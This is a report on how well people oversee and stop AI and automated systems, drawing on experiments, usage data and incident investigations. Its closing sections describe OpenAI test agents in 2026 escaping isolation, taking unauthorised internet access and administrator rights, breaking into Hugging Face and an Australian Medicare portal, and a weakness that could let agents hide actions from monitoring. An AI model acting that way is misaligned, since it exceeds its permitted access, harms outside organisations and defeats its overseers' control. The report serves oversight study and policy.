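Overriding a single decision is usually less hurried. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a large experiment on whether professionals prevent discrimination when they have the final say over an AI's recommendations. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) gives the full account, and a conference paper by the same team, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, describes the design and main results.

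The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes, which stood in for job performance. They also received a loan that tripled in value and decided how much to repay, which stood in for creditworthiness. The researchers then trained AI models to predict these results. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The "fair" models did not have this information.

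Next, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. 460 of the professionals had no AI, 474 had a fair one and 477 had a generic one. The experimenters paid them according to how well one of their chosen applicants had done. They told the professionals which kind of AI they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

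The warning made little difference, since people were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one. They followed neither very closely. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades higher, people chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice.

Yet the generic AI changed who got the job or the loan. Without AI, the professionals had favoured women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it turned into a preference for men. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair AI did not remove nationality bias. People's own preferences influenced their choices about as much with either AI as without one.

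Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that their participants showed aversion to algorithms rather than automation bias. This fairly describes how often people took the advice, but it could mislead readers about the risk. A reviewer who ignores most recommendations can still make a biased set of decisions if the few she follows all lean the same way.

The experiment is a better test of giving a human the final decision than of trained oversight. Nobody was assigned to look for discrimination or paid for preventing it, though this may be realistic. In interviews with 13 of the participants, the researchers found that people saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override, and said they rarely learned whether a decision had turned out well. The wholesaler's dispatcher would be in a similar position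 if her manager cared about punctuality and never mentioned fairness.

In a University of Washington experiment with 528 people, participants followed biased AI advice much more closely. They chose three of five candidates to interview, and the four qualified candidates had equal credentials (HRD, *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*). Names and affiliations signalled race. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants chose candidates of each race about equally often without AI or with neutral advice. When the advice favoured one group, participants favoured it too, in up to 90 per cent of cases.

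The equal credentials may explain the contrast with 55 per cent. If four candidates look equally good, a recommendation is an easy way to choose between them. The European professionals, however, could see differences in education, income and interview scores, and had opinions about which mattered. If so, a reviewer is most likely to be swayed by an AI's bias in close cases, where an outsider would also find it hardest to prove that she had chosen wrongly.

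### Whether people and machines do better together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people and AI together did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone.

That standard is strict because a combination can beat the person and still fail to beat the machine, as usually happened. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. But in an experiment on classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent.

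Vaccaro and colleagues found this pattern more generally. When people were better than the AI, combining the two improved on people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. MIT Sloan also lists creating content among the tasks where combinations do well.

This weakens the usual case for oversight, because companies tend to delegate the tasks that a machine does better. It does not mean that the wholesaler should remove its clerk. A clerk who sees only a few doubtful invoices has a different job from the people in most of these experiments, who received advice on every case and then decided. Fügener and colleagues found a benefit when the AI chose which cases to pass to people. The experiments also measured average accuracy, so a disastrous error counted the same as a trivial one.

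Experimenters have only started to test how people supervise agents that take several steps. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) had 248 people use an AI agent for six simulated everyday tasks, such as booking flights and paying by credit card. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step, and the study varied how involved people were in planning and in execution. Involvement during execution could help when the plan was good, but people easily trusted a bad plan if it looked plausible. An invoice agent's plan to update a supplier's bank details and then pay would look plausible too.

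Approving the final product is not clearly safer than approving the plan. In Yang's experiment, most people whose assistant had quietly altered their letter sent it anyway.

### When review does more harm than good

Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions, of which 200 are wrong. A reviewer checks them all and corrects 120 of the errors, but she also reverses 3 per cent of the 9,800 correct decisions, which creates 294 new errors. Her review raises the number of errors from 200 to 374, made up of the 80 she left uncorrected and the 294 she introduced.

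Her manager might not notice that 71 per cent of her 414 reversals were mistakes, because she can point to 120 cases where she was clearly right.

If all errors cost the same, her review helps only if she creates fewer than 120 errors, so she must wrongly reverse less than 120 / 9,800 = 1.2 per cent of the correct decisions. In general, let *e* be the system's error rate, *h* the share of errors that the reviewer catches and *f* the share of correct decisions that she reverses. Review then reduces the number of errors only if

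f < h × e / (1 − e).

The limit falls as the system improves. If the provider reduces the errors from 200 to 50 and the reviewer still catches 60 per cent, she can wrongly reverse only 0.3 per cent of the correct decisions before she adds more errors than she removes. A software update can therefore make a reviewer harmful even if she works exactly as she did before. She is also likely to be paying less attention by then.

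Errors rarely all cost the same, though. Review is worth its wrongful reversals if

h × e × M > f × (1 − e) × R,

where M is the cost of an error that nobody corrects and R is the cost of wrongly reversing a correct decision. With the figures above, M has to be more than 294 / 120 = 2.45 times R. The amounts in the table are invented.

| Case | Cost of a missed error | Cost of a wrongful reversal | Saved by 120 corrections | Lost through 294 wrongful reversals | Net effect |
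|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All errors cost the same | €100 | €100 | €12,000 | €29,400 | −€17,400 |
| The agent pays forged invoices, and the clerk delays some genuine ones by a day | €400 | €10 | €48,000 | €2,940 | +€45,060 |
| The program approves unpunctual hauliers, and the dispatcher rejects some punctual ones | €50 | €600 | €6,000 | €176,400 | −€170,400 |

In the invoice case, the same poor reviewer is well worth having. Even if each check takes a minute and her time costs 30 euros an hour, the review costs about 5,000 euros and saves nine times as much.

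The haulier case is harder because the haulier, not the wholesaler, loses the 600 euros of income. If rejecting a haulier costs the wholesaler only 10 euros in paperwork, the wholesaler gains 3,060 euros overall and has no financial reason to stop a review that costs the hauliers 176,400 euros.

The wholesaler could also have the reviewer check fewer decisions. Suppose the system flags the 500 decisions it rates as least certain, and these include 100 of the 200 errors. If she catches 60 per cent of those errors and wrongly reverses 3 per cent of the 400 correct decisions, she removes 60 errors and adds 12. The total falls from 200 to 152, and she checks only a twentieth of the decisions. The gain depends entirely on how well the flags pick out errors. If the 500 were a random sample, they would contain about 10 errors, and she would correct about 6 and add nearly 15.

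### Green's case against relying on oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 such policies and argues that they can do harm even when everyone follows them. Some restricted decisions made solely by machine, some stressed that officials remain free to depart from an algorithm's advice, and some required human involvement to be meaningful.

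He argues that the evidence suggests people cannot do what these policies expect of them, yet the policies make a flawed or controversial algorithm look acceptable because a human is supposedly checking it. An agency can then adopt a system it would otherwise have had to reject, and both the agency and the software company can blame the official at the end of the process when something goes wrong.

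Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only after democratic approval.

The experiments support the first step of his argument well. The second step is about politics, and no experiment with hiring choices can show that an agency would have rejected a system without an overseer to point to. The second step is plausible, particularly where an agency wants to save money and needs an answer for its critics. But a rule can also have the opposite effect if it forces an agency to hire reviewers who discover that the system doesn't work.

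The usual reply is that most of the experiments test bad oversight, and that people do poorly because they are given too many cases, too little information and no training. Better design, a lighter workload and selective review might change the results. Green could accept this, since he asks for evidence that oversight works and does not claim that it never could. The remaining dispute is whether an agency may use a system while it improves the oversight, or must wait until it has shown that the oversight is effective. The answer should depend partly on how well the proposed improvements have done in trials.

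### Trials of remedies

Explanations are the most popular remedy, and the results are mixed. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal and colleagues, 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Gaudeul and colleagues showed professionals how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade. The professionals resisted the biased AI no better than the fair one, but the experiment had no comparison group without explanations. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from explanations across their 106 experiments.

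*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2023) reports a better result. In five studies, 731 people solved mazes with an AI's help. Explanations reduced blind acceptance when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than working it out. That seems the right test for explanations at the wholesaler. "This supplier is usually reliable" gives the clerk nothing to check, but seeing the old and new bank details side by side lets her spot a change in two seconds.

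Another remedy is to make people think before they see or accept the advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked 199 people to choose ingredients that would lower the carbohydrates in a meal. Some had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it. These people accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who simply received a suggestion with an explanation, though they still accepted some. The designs mainly helped people who enjoy thinking hard. Participants gave the most effective designs the worst ratings, so a company that chooses software by asking staff what they like may reject the most effective version.

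HRD reports that bias in the Washington experiment fell 13 per cent when participants first took an implicit association test, one of the possible remedies. The test measures how quickly someone connects a group with particular qualities. The effect is modest and comes from a single session, and nobody knows whether it would last through a year of screening applications.

Training helps more if people experience failures than if they only hear about them. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 participants run a simulated plant with a computer that diagnosed faults. Those who encountered wrong diagnoses during training later checked the computer's advice more thoroughly. The training did not completely eliminate insufficient checking, and the sample was small. The result agrees with Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that practice alone does not overcome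 complacency, because people who practise with a reliable system mostly learn that they don't need to check it.

The same idea can work on the job, by planting errors among the real cases. The main evidence comes from visual search. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to find tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 in 100 did. Wolfe and colleagues (2007) later found that short sessions with many targets and immediate feedback helped people keep up their performance when targets became rare again.

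Those later experiments also showed that people who expect few targets see them just as well but are less willing to report one. Planted errors make them more willing, so they will miss fewer real problems but raise more false alarms. That could make things worse for the clerk who already reverses 3 per cent of correct decisions. The wholesaler would have to count both kinds of mistake, and tell her about her wrongful holds as well as the forgeries she let through.

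Bainbridge thought it would be a mistake to raise a computer's failure rate artificially, because operators would stop trusting it. She cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which a computer aid made performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work. The wholesaler could reduce this risk by telling the clerk that some forgeries are tests, revealing each one straight after her decision, and leaving them out of the agent's published error rate. The wholesaler must also ensure that the test payments cannot reach the bank.

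None of these trials tested the full proposal in the reply to Green, which combines a lighter workload, selective review, realistic training and feedback in one workplace. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend testing the AI beforehand and also monitoring the final decisions after a person has intervened. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) adds that decision-makers should see data on their own performance and possible biases. Both recommendations are sensible, but the experiment did not test either.

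### From the laboratory to the workplace

Experimenters need errors to happen often, or they would have too few to measure. A participant who judges 12 pairs of applicants cannot show how she would handle one bad payment in 5,000. Results on visual search suggest that laboratory figures are more likely to overstate than understate how often people would catch a very reliable agent's errors. An hour-long experiment also ends before participants' skills can fade.

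Researchers often have little choice but to use simulations. Aylin Caliskan, the Washington study's senior author, told HRD that real hiring data is almost impossible to obtain because it is so sensitive. A simulation also let her team set exactly how biased the advice was, which no employer could have let them do. But the decisions did not affect anyone's job, and participants did not have to explain an unwelcome choice to a manager.

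Pressure at work can lead people to override a system too often or too rarely. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift because the operators otherwise switched it to manual. These operators were overriding the machine too often, which a laboratory measure of complacency would not have detected. Elsewhere, staff may leave a system running because a false alarm would embarrass them.

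The largest gap in the research is how people decide to shut down a system when doing so would interrupt their colleagues' work and might later prove unnecessary. In the hiring and lending experiments, people could reject individual recommendations without consequences, but they couldn't shut down the system.

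## Usage records and incident reports

Companies that sell AI agents can record how often users stop the agents. These records come from people's own work, with deadlines and consequences that researchers can't reproduce in a laboratory. But on most days nothing serious goes wrong, so the records contain little information about the stops that matter most. Accident investigations provide some of that missing information.

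### How people supervise a coding agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers late 2025 and early 2026. The company examined how people use Claude Code, its coding agent, and almost a million individual actions that customers' agents took through its API.

By default, Claude Code asks for approval before each action, such as editing a file, but a user can switch on automatic approval. Anthropic measured how many sessions ran on full automatic approval and how many turns the user interrupted. A turn starts when the agent begins work and ends when the agent finishes or asks a question, or when the user stops it.

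Users with more experience were more likely to use full automatic approval and also interrupted more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40 per cent. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted 5 per cent of turns, while more experienced users interrupted about 9 per cent.

Anthropic interprets this as a change of method. A beginner who approves every action in advance rarely has a reason to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent run and steps in when something needs correcting. That would be a different kind of control, but not necessarily a weaker one. This reading is plausible, but the figures could have other explanations. Longer turns could raise the interruption rate even if users watched no more closely. Someone who interrupts once for every 20 minutes of the agent's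 work would interrupt about 5 per cent of one-minute turns, but about 10 per cent of two-minute turns. Anthropic notes that experienced users may set harder tasks, which need more human input. People who reach 750 sessions are also those who didn't give up on the agent, so they may have trusted it more from the start.

Most interruptions appear to be ordinary steering. In a sample of 500,000, users stepped in to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32 per cent of cases, and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17 per cent. Nobody counted the harmful actions that users failed to interrupt, so an interruption rate of 9 per cent does not show whether users catch nearly every serious mistake or hardly any.

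Whether the change reduces control depends on whether the agent's actions can be undone, because people interrupt them only after they have begun. Anthropic classed only 0.8 per cent of the actions on its programming interface as irreversible; sending an e-mail to a customer is one example. It advises against requiring people to approve every action, because this adds friction without necessarily adding safety. The experiments on inattentive reviewers support that advice, though Anthropic also has a commercial interest in it because it sells agents. Requiring approval only for irreversible actions would affect fewer than one in a hundred actions and avoid most of the friction.

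Human involvement also fell as tasks became more complex. Anthropic found some form of human involvement in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on the most complex. Both figures are upper limits because the company used Claude to classify the actions, and Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask a question more often than its users interrupted it. These pauses are useful, but users still need to be able to stop the system themselves.

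Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. But employees of an agent's maker are unusual users, and Claude judged what counted as success.

There is little independent data. Sarkar (2025), an outside study that Anthropic cites, found that experienced developers were more likely to accept code written by an agent. This is consistent with the figures on approval but doesn't cover interruption. Cursor, which sells a rival coding tool, reports that its software interrupts the user at least once in about 7 per cent of chats in automatic review mode. That figure can't be compared with Anthropic's because it counts the software interrupting the person, and Cursor is also describing its own product. *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, from the computer-security newsletter Resilient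 Cyber, reports that people approve 93 per cent of agents' requests for permission. Someone who read every request would approve just as many if 93 in 100 were harmless, so the rate alone doesn't show that people are careless.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, the American share-trading firm Knight Capital lost more than 460 million dollars because its order-routing software kept buying and selling shares after filling customers' orders. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found in an October 2013 order that a technician had copied new code to only seven of eight servers. On the eighth, incoming orders set off an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003.

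Between 8:01 and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After trading began, the software sent out millions of orders in about 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders.

Knight's staff had the authority to disconnect the system, but nobody noticed the warning, and then they looked for the cause and attempted a repair while the system was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which set off the old function there too and increased the losses. Knight had no procedure for such an emergency. The company was losing roughly 10 million dollars a minute, so even a crude rule to disconnect first would have saved most of the money.

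### The test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, published its findings in 2019.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and did not predict her path correctly. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before hard braking so that false alarms would not cause violent manoeuvres, and the car did not warn the operator during that second. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact, which was too late to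 help because drivers usually need much longer than that to resume control.

The operator was supposed to watch the road without waiting for an alert, but she had been looking at her phone. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor oversight of its operators as a contributing cause. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one and rarely checked the video it recorded of them. It had also disabled the car manufacturer's emergency braking while Uber's software was in control.

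The operator failed to notice the danger in time, and Uber had relied on that one person's attention during a monotonous drive. The operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors did not criminally charge Uber.

### Two 737 MAX crashes and a flight that landed

Boeing's 737 MAX had a program called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated the nose was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and Boeing had left the program out of the pilots' manual. Pilots could disable it with two switches that cut electric power to the trim system, which adjusts the angle of the horizontal tail.

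On 28 October 2018, the sensor on a Lion Air plane gave false readings during a flight from Bali to Jakarta, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The pilots, with an off-duty colleague in the cockpit, stopped it with the two switches, then adjusted the trim by hand for the rest of the flight and landed safely. This is the clearest success among these cases. The pilots recognised that the trim was moving when it shouldn't, had the switches within reach, and had enough height and time to fly the plane without MCAS.

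According to the final report by Indonesia's transport safety committee, the first crew's written account of the faults did not mention that they had used the switches. The airline put the plane back into service, and the next morning another crew met the same problem without knowing what had solved it. The captain countered the program more than 20 times before he handed control to his first officer. The plane crashed about 11 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. The first crew had intervened successfully, but the information needed to ground the plane never reached anyone who could act on it.

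Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then told pilots about the switches but did not ground the fleet. In a December 2018 analysis, which a congressional committee later published, the FAA estimated that without a correction the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines crew got false readings shortly after take-off. They used the switches, but the tail stayed at the angle where MCAS had left it, and at their speed they could not move it back by hand. The flight data indicates that they restored the power, after which MCAS pushed the nose down again. The plane crashed six minutes into the flight, killing all 157 people on board.

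In the Ethiopian crash, the crew switched the system off, but this did not make the aircraft safe. Investigators disagree about how much the crew contributed. The NTSB thought Ethiopia's final report paid too little attention to the crew's performance, including their failure to reduce engine thrust. Even so, Boeing had designed the remedy assuming that pilots would react to the fault within seconds, without testing how they would respond with all the accompanying alarms going off. The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019, more than four months after the first crash, and kept it grounded for 20 months.

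### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It had switched off some of their safeguards for the tests and meant to keep the agents isolated from the internet and from one another. The agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The table below gives the sequence of events from OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 and adds Hugging Face's response.

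| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Gained internet access that OpenAI had not allowed, during earlier training | An OpenAI team noticed some of it around this time |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights over an internal service | An alert led responders to the test, and on-call staff advised that it did not have to stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Responders found the intrusion, took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
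| 7–8 July | Reached the internet again | OpenAI had restarted the tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected them and cut off their access |
| 19–20 July | Gained control of more of OpenAI's own systems | After a new alert, OpenAI connected its agents with the intrusion and stopped the tests |

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) of 16 July, the company reported no evidence that the agents had tampered with the public models and datasets on its site. OpenAI read the disclosure and contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data.

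OpenAI could have stopped the tests at any point. On 27 June it had an alert, an explanation of where the activity came from and people on call, and those people decided to let the test continue. The process failed at that decision, two weeks before anyone outside the company came to harm. On 5 July responders intervened, but they repaired the service and restarted the tests without realising how extensively the agents were communicating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. The outcome was less obvious at the time than it is now, but the responders on 5 July had already found an intruder with administrator rights.

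The harm to Hugging Face ended without OpenAI's help. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), the agents' last action there was at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, after Hugging Face's security team had cut network access. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimated that about 700 agents took part in the attack. They found that a large fraction of the runs had already ended early on 12 July, but could not establish why.

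Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and mostly examined what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. Their review did not cover OpenAI's own investigation, so the account of who knew what, and when, is largely the company's. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although Wijk and colleagues say they marked any important redaction. A reader of the forum version, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, called for the access and editorial independence that the NTSB has. The contrast is fair, since Uber could not edit the findings in the Tempe case.

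OpenAI took longer to stop every copy of the model than to stop the tests. By 23 July, staff had reported that everything running on the research model mainly responsible, or on closely related models, was shut down. On 29 July they found another version still in use.

OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors detect something worrying. If the people on call for a severe alert cannot rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, they are now expected to pause the activity by default. Under that rule, the advice of 27 June would have required proof that the alert was false. An hour may still be too long once an attack is under way. On 11 July, the agents shared working credentials with one another only 26 minutes after first seeing Hugging Face's internal settings. The rule is useful mainly because it makes people act on the earlier signs. OpenAI also claims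 that its present monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but the company improved its monitoring after learning what to look for.

### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Australia), another OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament.

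OpenAI found this out only in August, when it searched the records of past training and testing. Its security team had documented the incident by 12 August, but the company did not write to Services Australia, which runs Medicare, until 10 September. It sent the e-mail at 2:42 in the morning to an address for tips from the public, and staff saw it about 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening, 88 days after the agent had entered it. The prime minister's office learned of the incident on 19 September.

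This timeline records nobody stopping the agent. Nobody saw a sign of its action, so the first step towards stopping it was missing. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, accepted at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the breach might never have come to light without the company's e-mail. OpenAI said that it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records. But the weakness remained open all summer to anyone else who found it, including during the four weeks when OpenAI knew about it and the agency did not.

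Kwon apologised and said the company had wanted to understand the facts before informing anyone. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) quotes his conclusion that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". He also told the committee that an alarm now goes off if a model in training uses the internet in a way it shouldn't. The alarm did not prevent a later hack, but it allowed OpenAI to tell the state of New South Wales within 48 hours rather than 12 weeks, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

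Services Australia never decided to delegate anything to OpenAI's agent and had no means of stopping it. It could only close its own portal, which also shut out legitimate users, and only after someone told it there was a reason to. Hugging Face was better placed because it noticed the intruder itself. Herzberg had no such defence. The passengers on the two planes chose to fly but had not chosen MCAS, and they couldn't reach the switches. The EGE gave the power to terminate to "users", but none of these people was a user of the system that harmed them.

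### OpenAI stops its own training

OpenAI has also stopped systems on a much larger scale. After the Hugging Face incident, it paused its most advanced models in research settings where they could execute code. On 25 July it ended all training and use of the research model mainly responsible and moved the saved copies to restricted storage.

In September, a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI suspended training and internal use of its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the live internet. OpenAI repaired these flaws, restricted network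 access and improved its shutdown systems before resuming training.

The pause exposed real weaknesses and shows that a developer can stop valuable work when it has the authority and a reason. But OpenAI alone decided when to stop, what to repair and when the repairs were good enough. By contrast, the FAA decided when the 737 MAX could fly again in the United States, and Uber needed Pennsylvania's permission before it resumed testing on public roads there in December 2018. Hugging Face and Services Australia had no comparable say.

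Outside checks on OpenAI's safeguards remain limited. METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that, in a separate review earlier in the year, they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

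### Why the cases can't be turned into a rate

A single well-documented accident can show that a stop can fail in a particular way, but not how often this happens, because investigators rarely write reports about stops that worked. The Lion Air crew's success on 28 October is widely known only because the same plane crashed the next day, with the faulty sensor still in place.

The figures from OpenAI's review don't provide a rate either. The company has searched billions of training and test runs and informed more than 100 organisations of incidents. Dividing the second number by the first could make incidents look rarer than they are, because most of those runs may never have had a chance to reach an outside system, and one incident can involve hundreds of agents. The search also finds only what OpenAI's tools recognise. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had reviewed hundreds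 of millions of transcripts without finding a similar breach of an Australian government site, but its review has the same limitation.

METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. To measure how well people can stop these systems, the logs would also have to include uneventful cases. For every alert, they would need to show whether someone decided to stop the system, how long it took to reach a safe state, and what it did in the meantime. OpenAI's on-call staff would then have had to record that they considered a stop on 27 June and decided against it, whether or not anything happened at Hugging Face.
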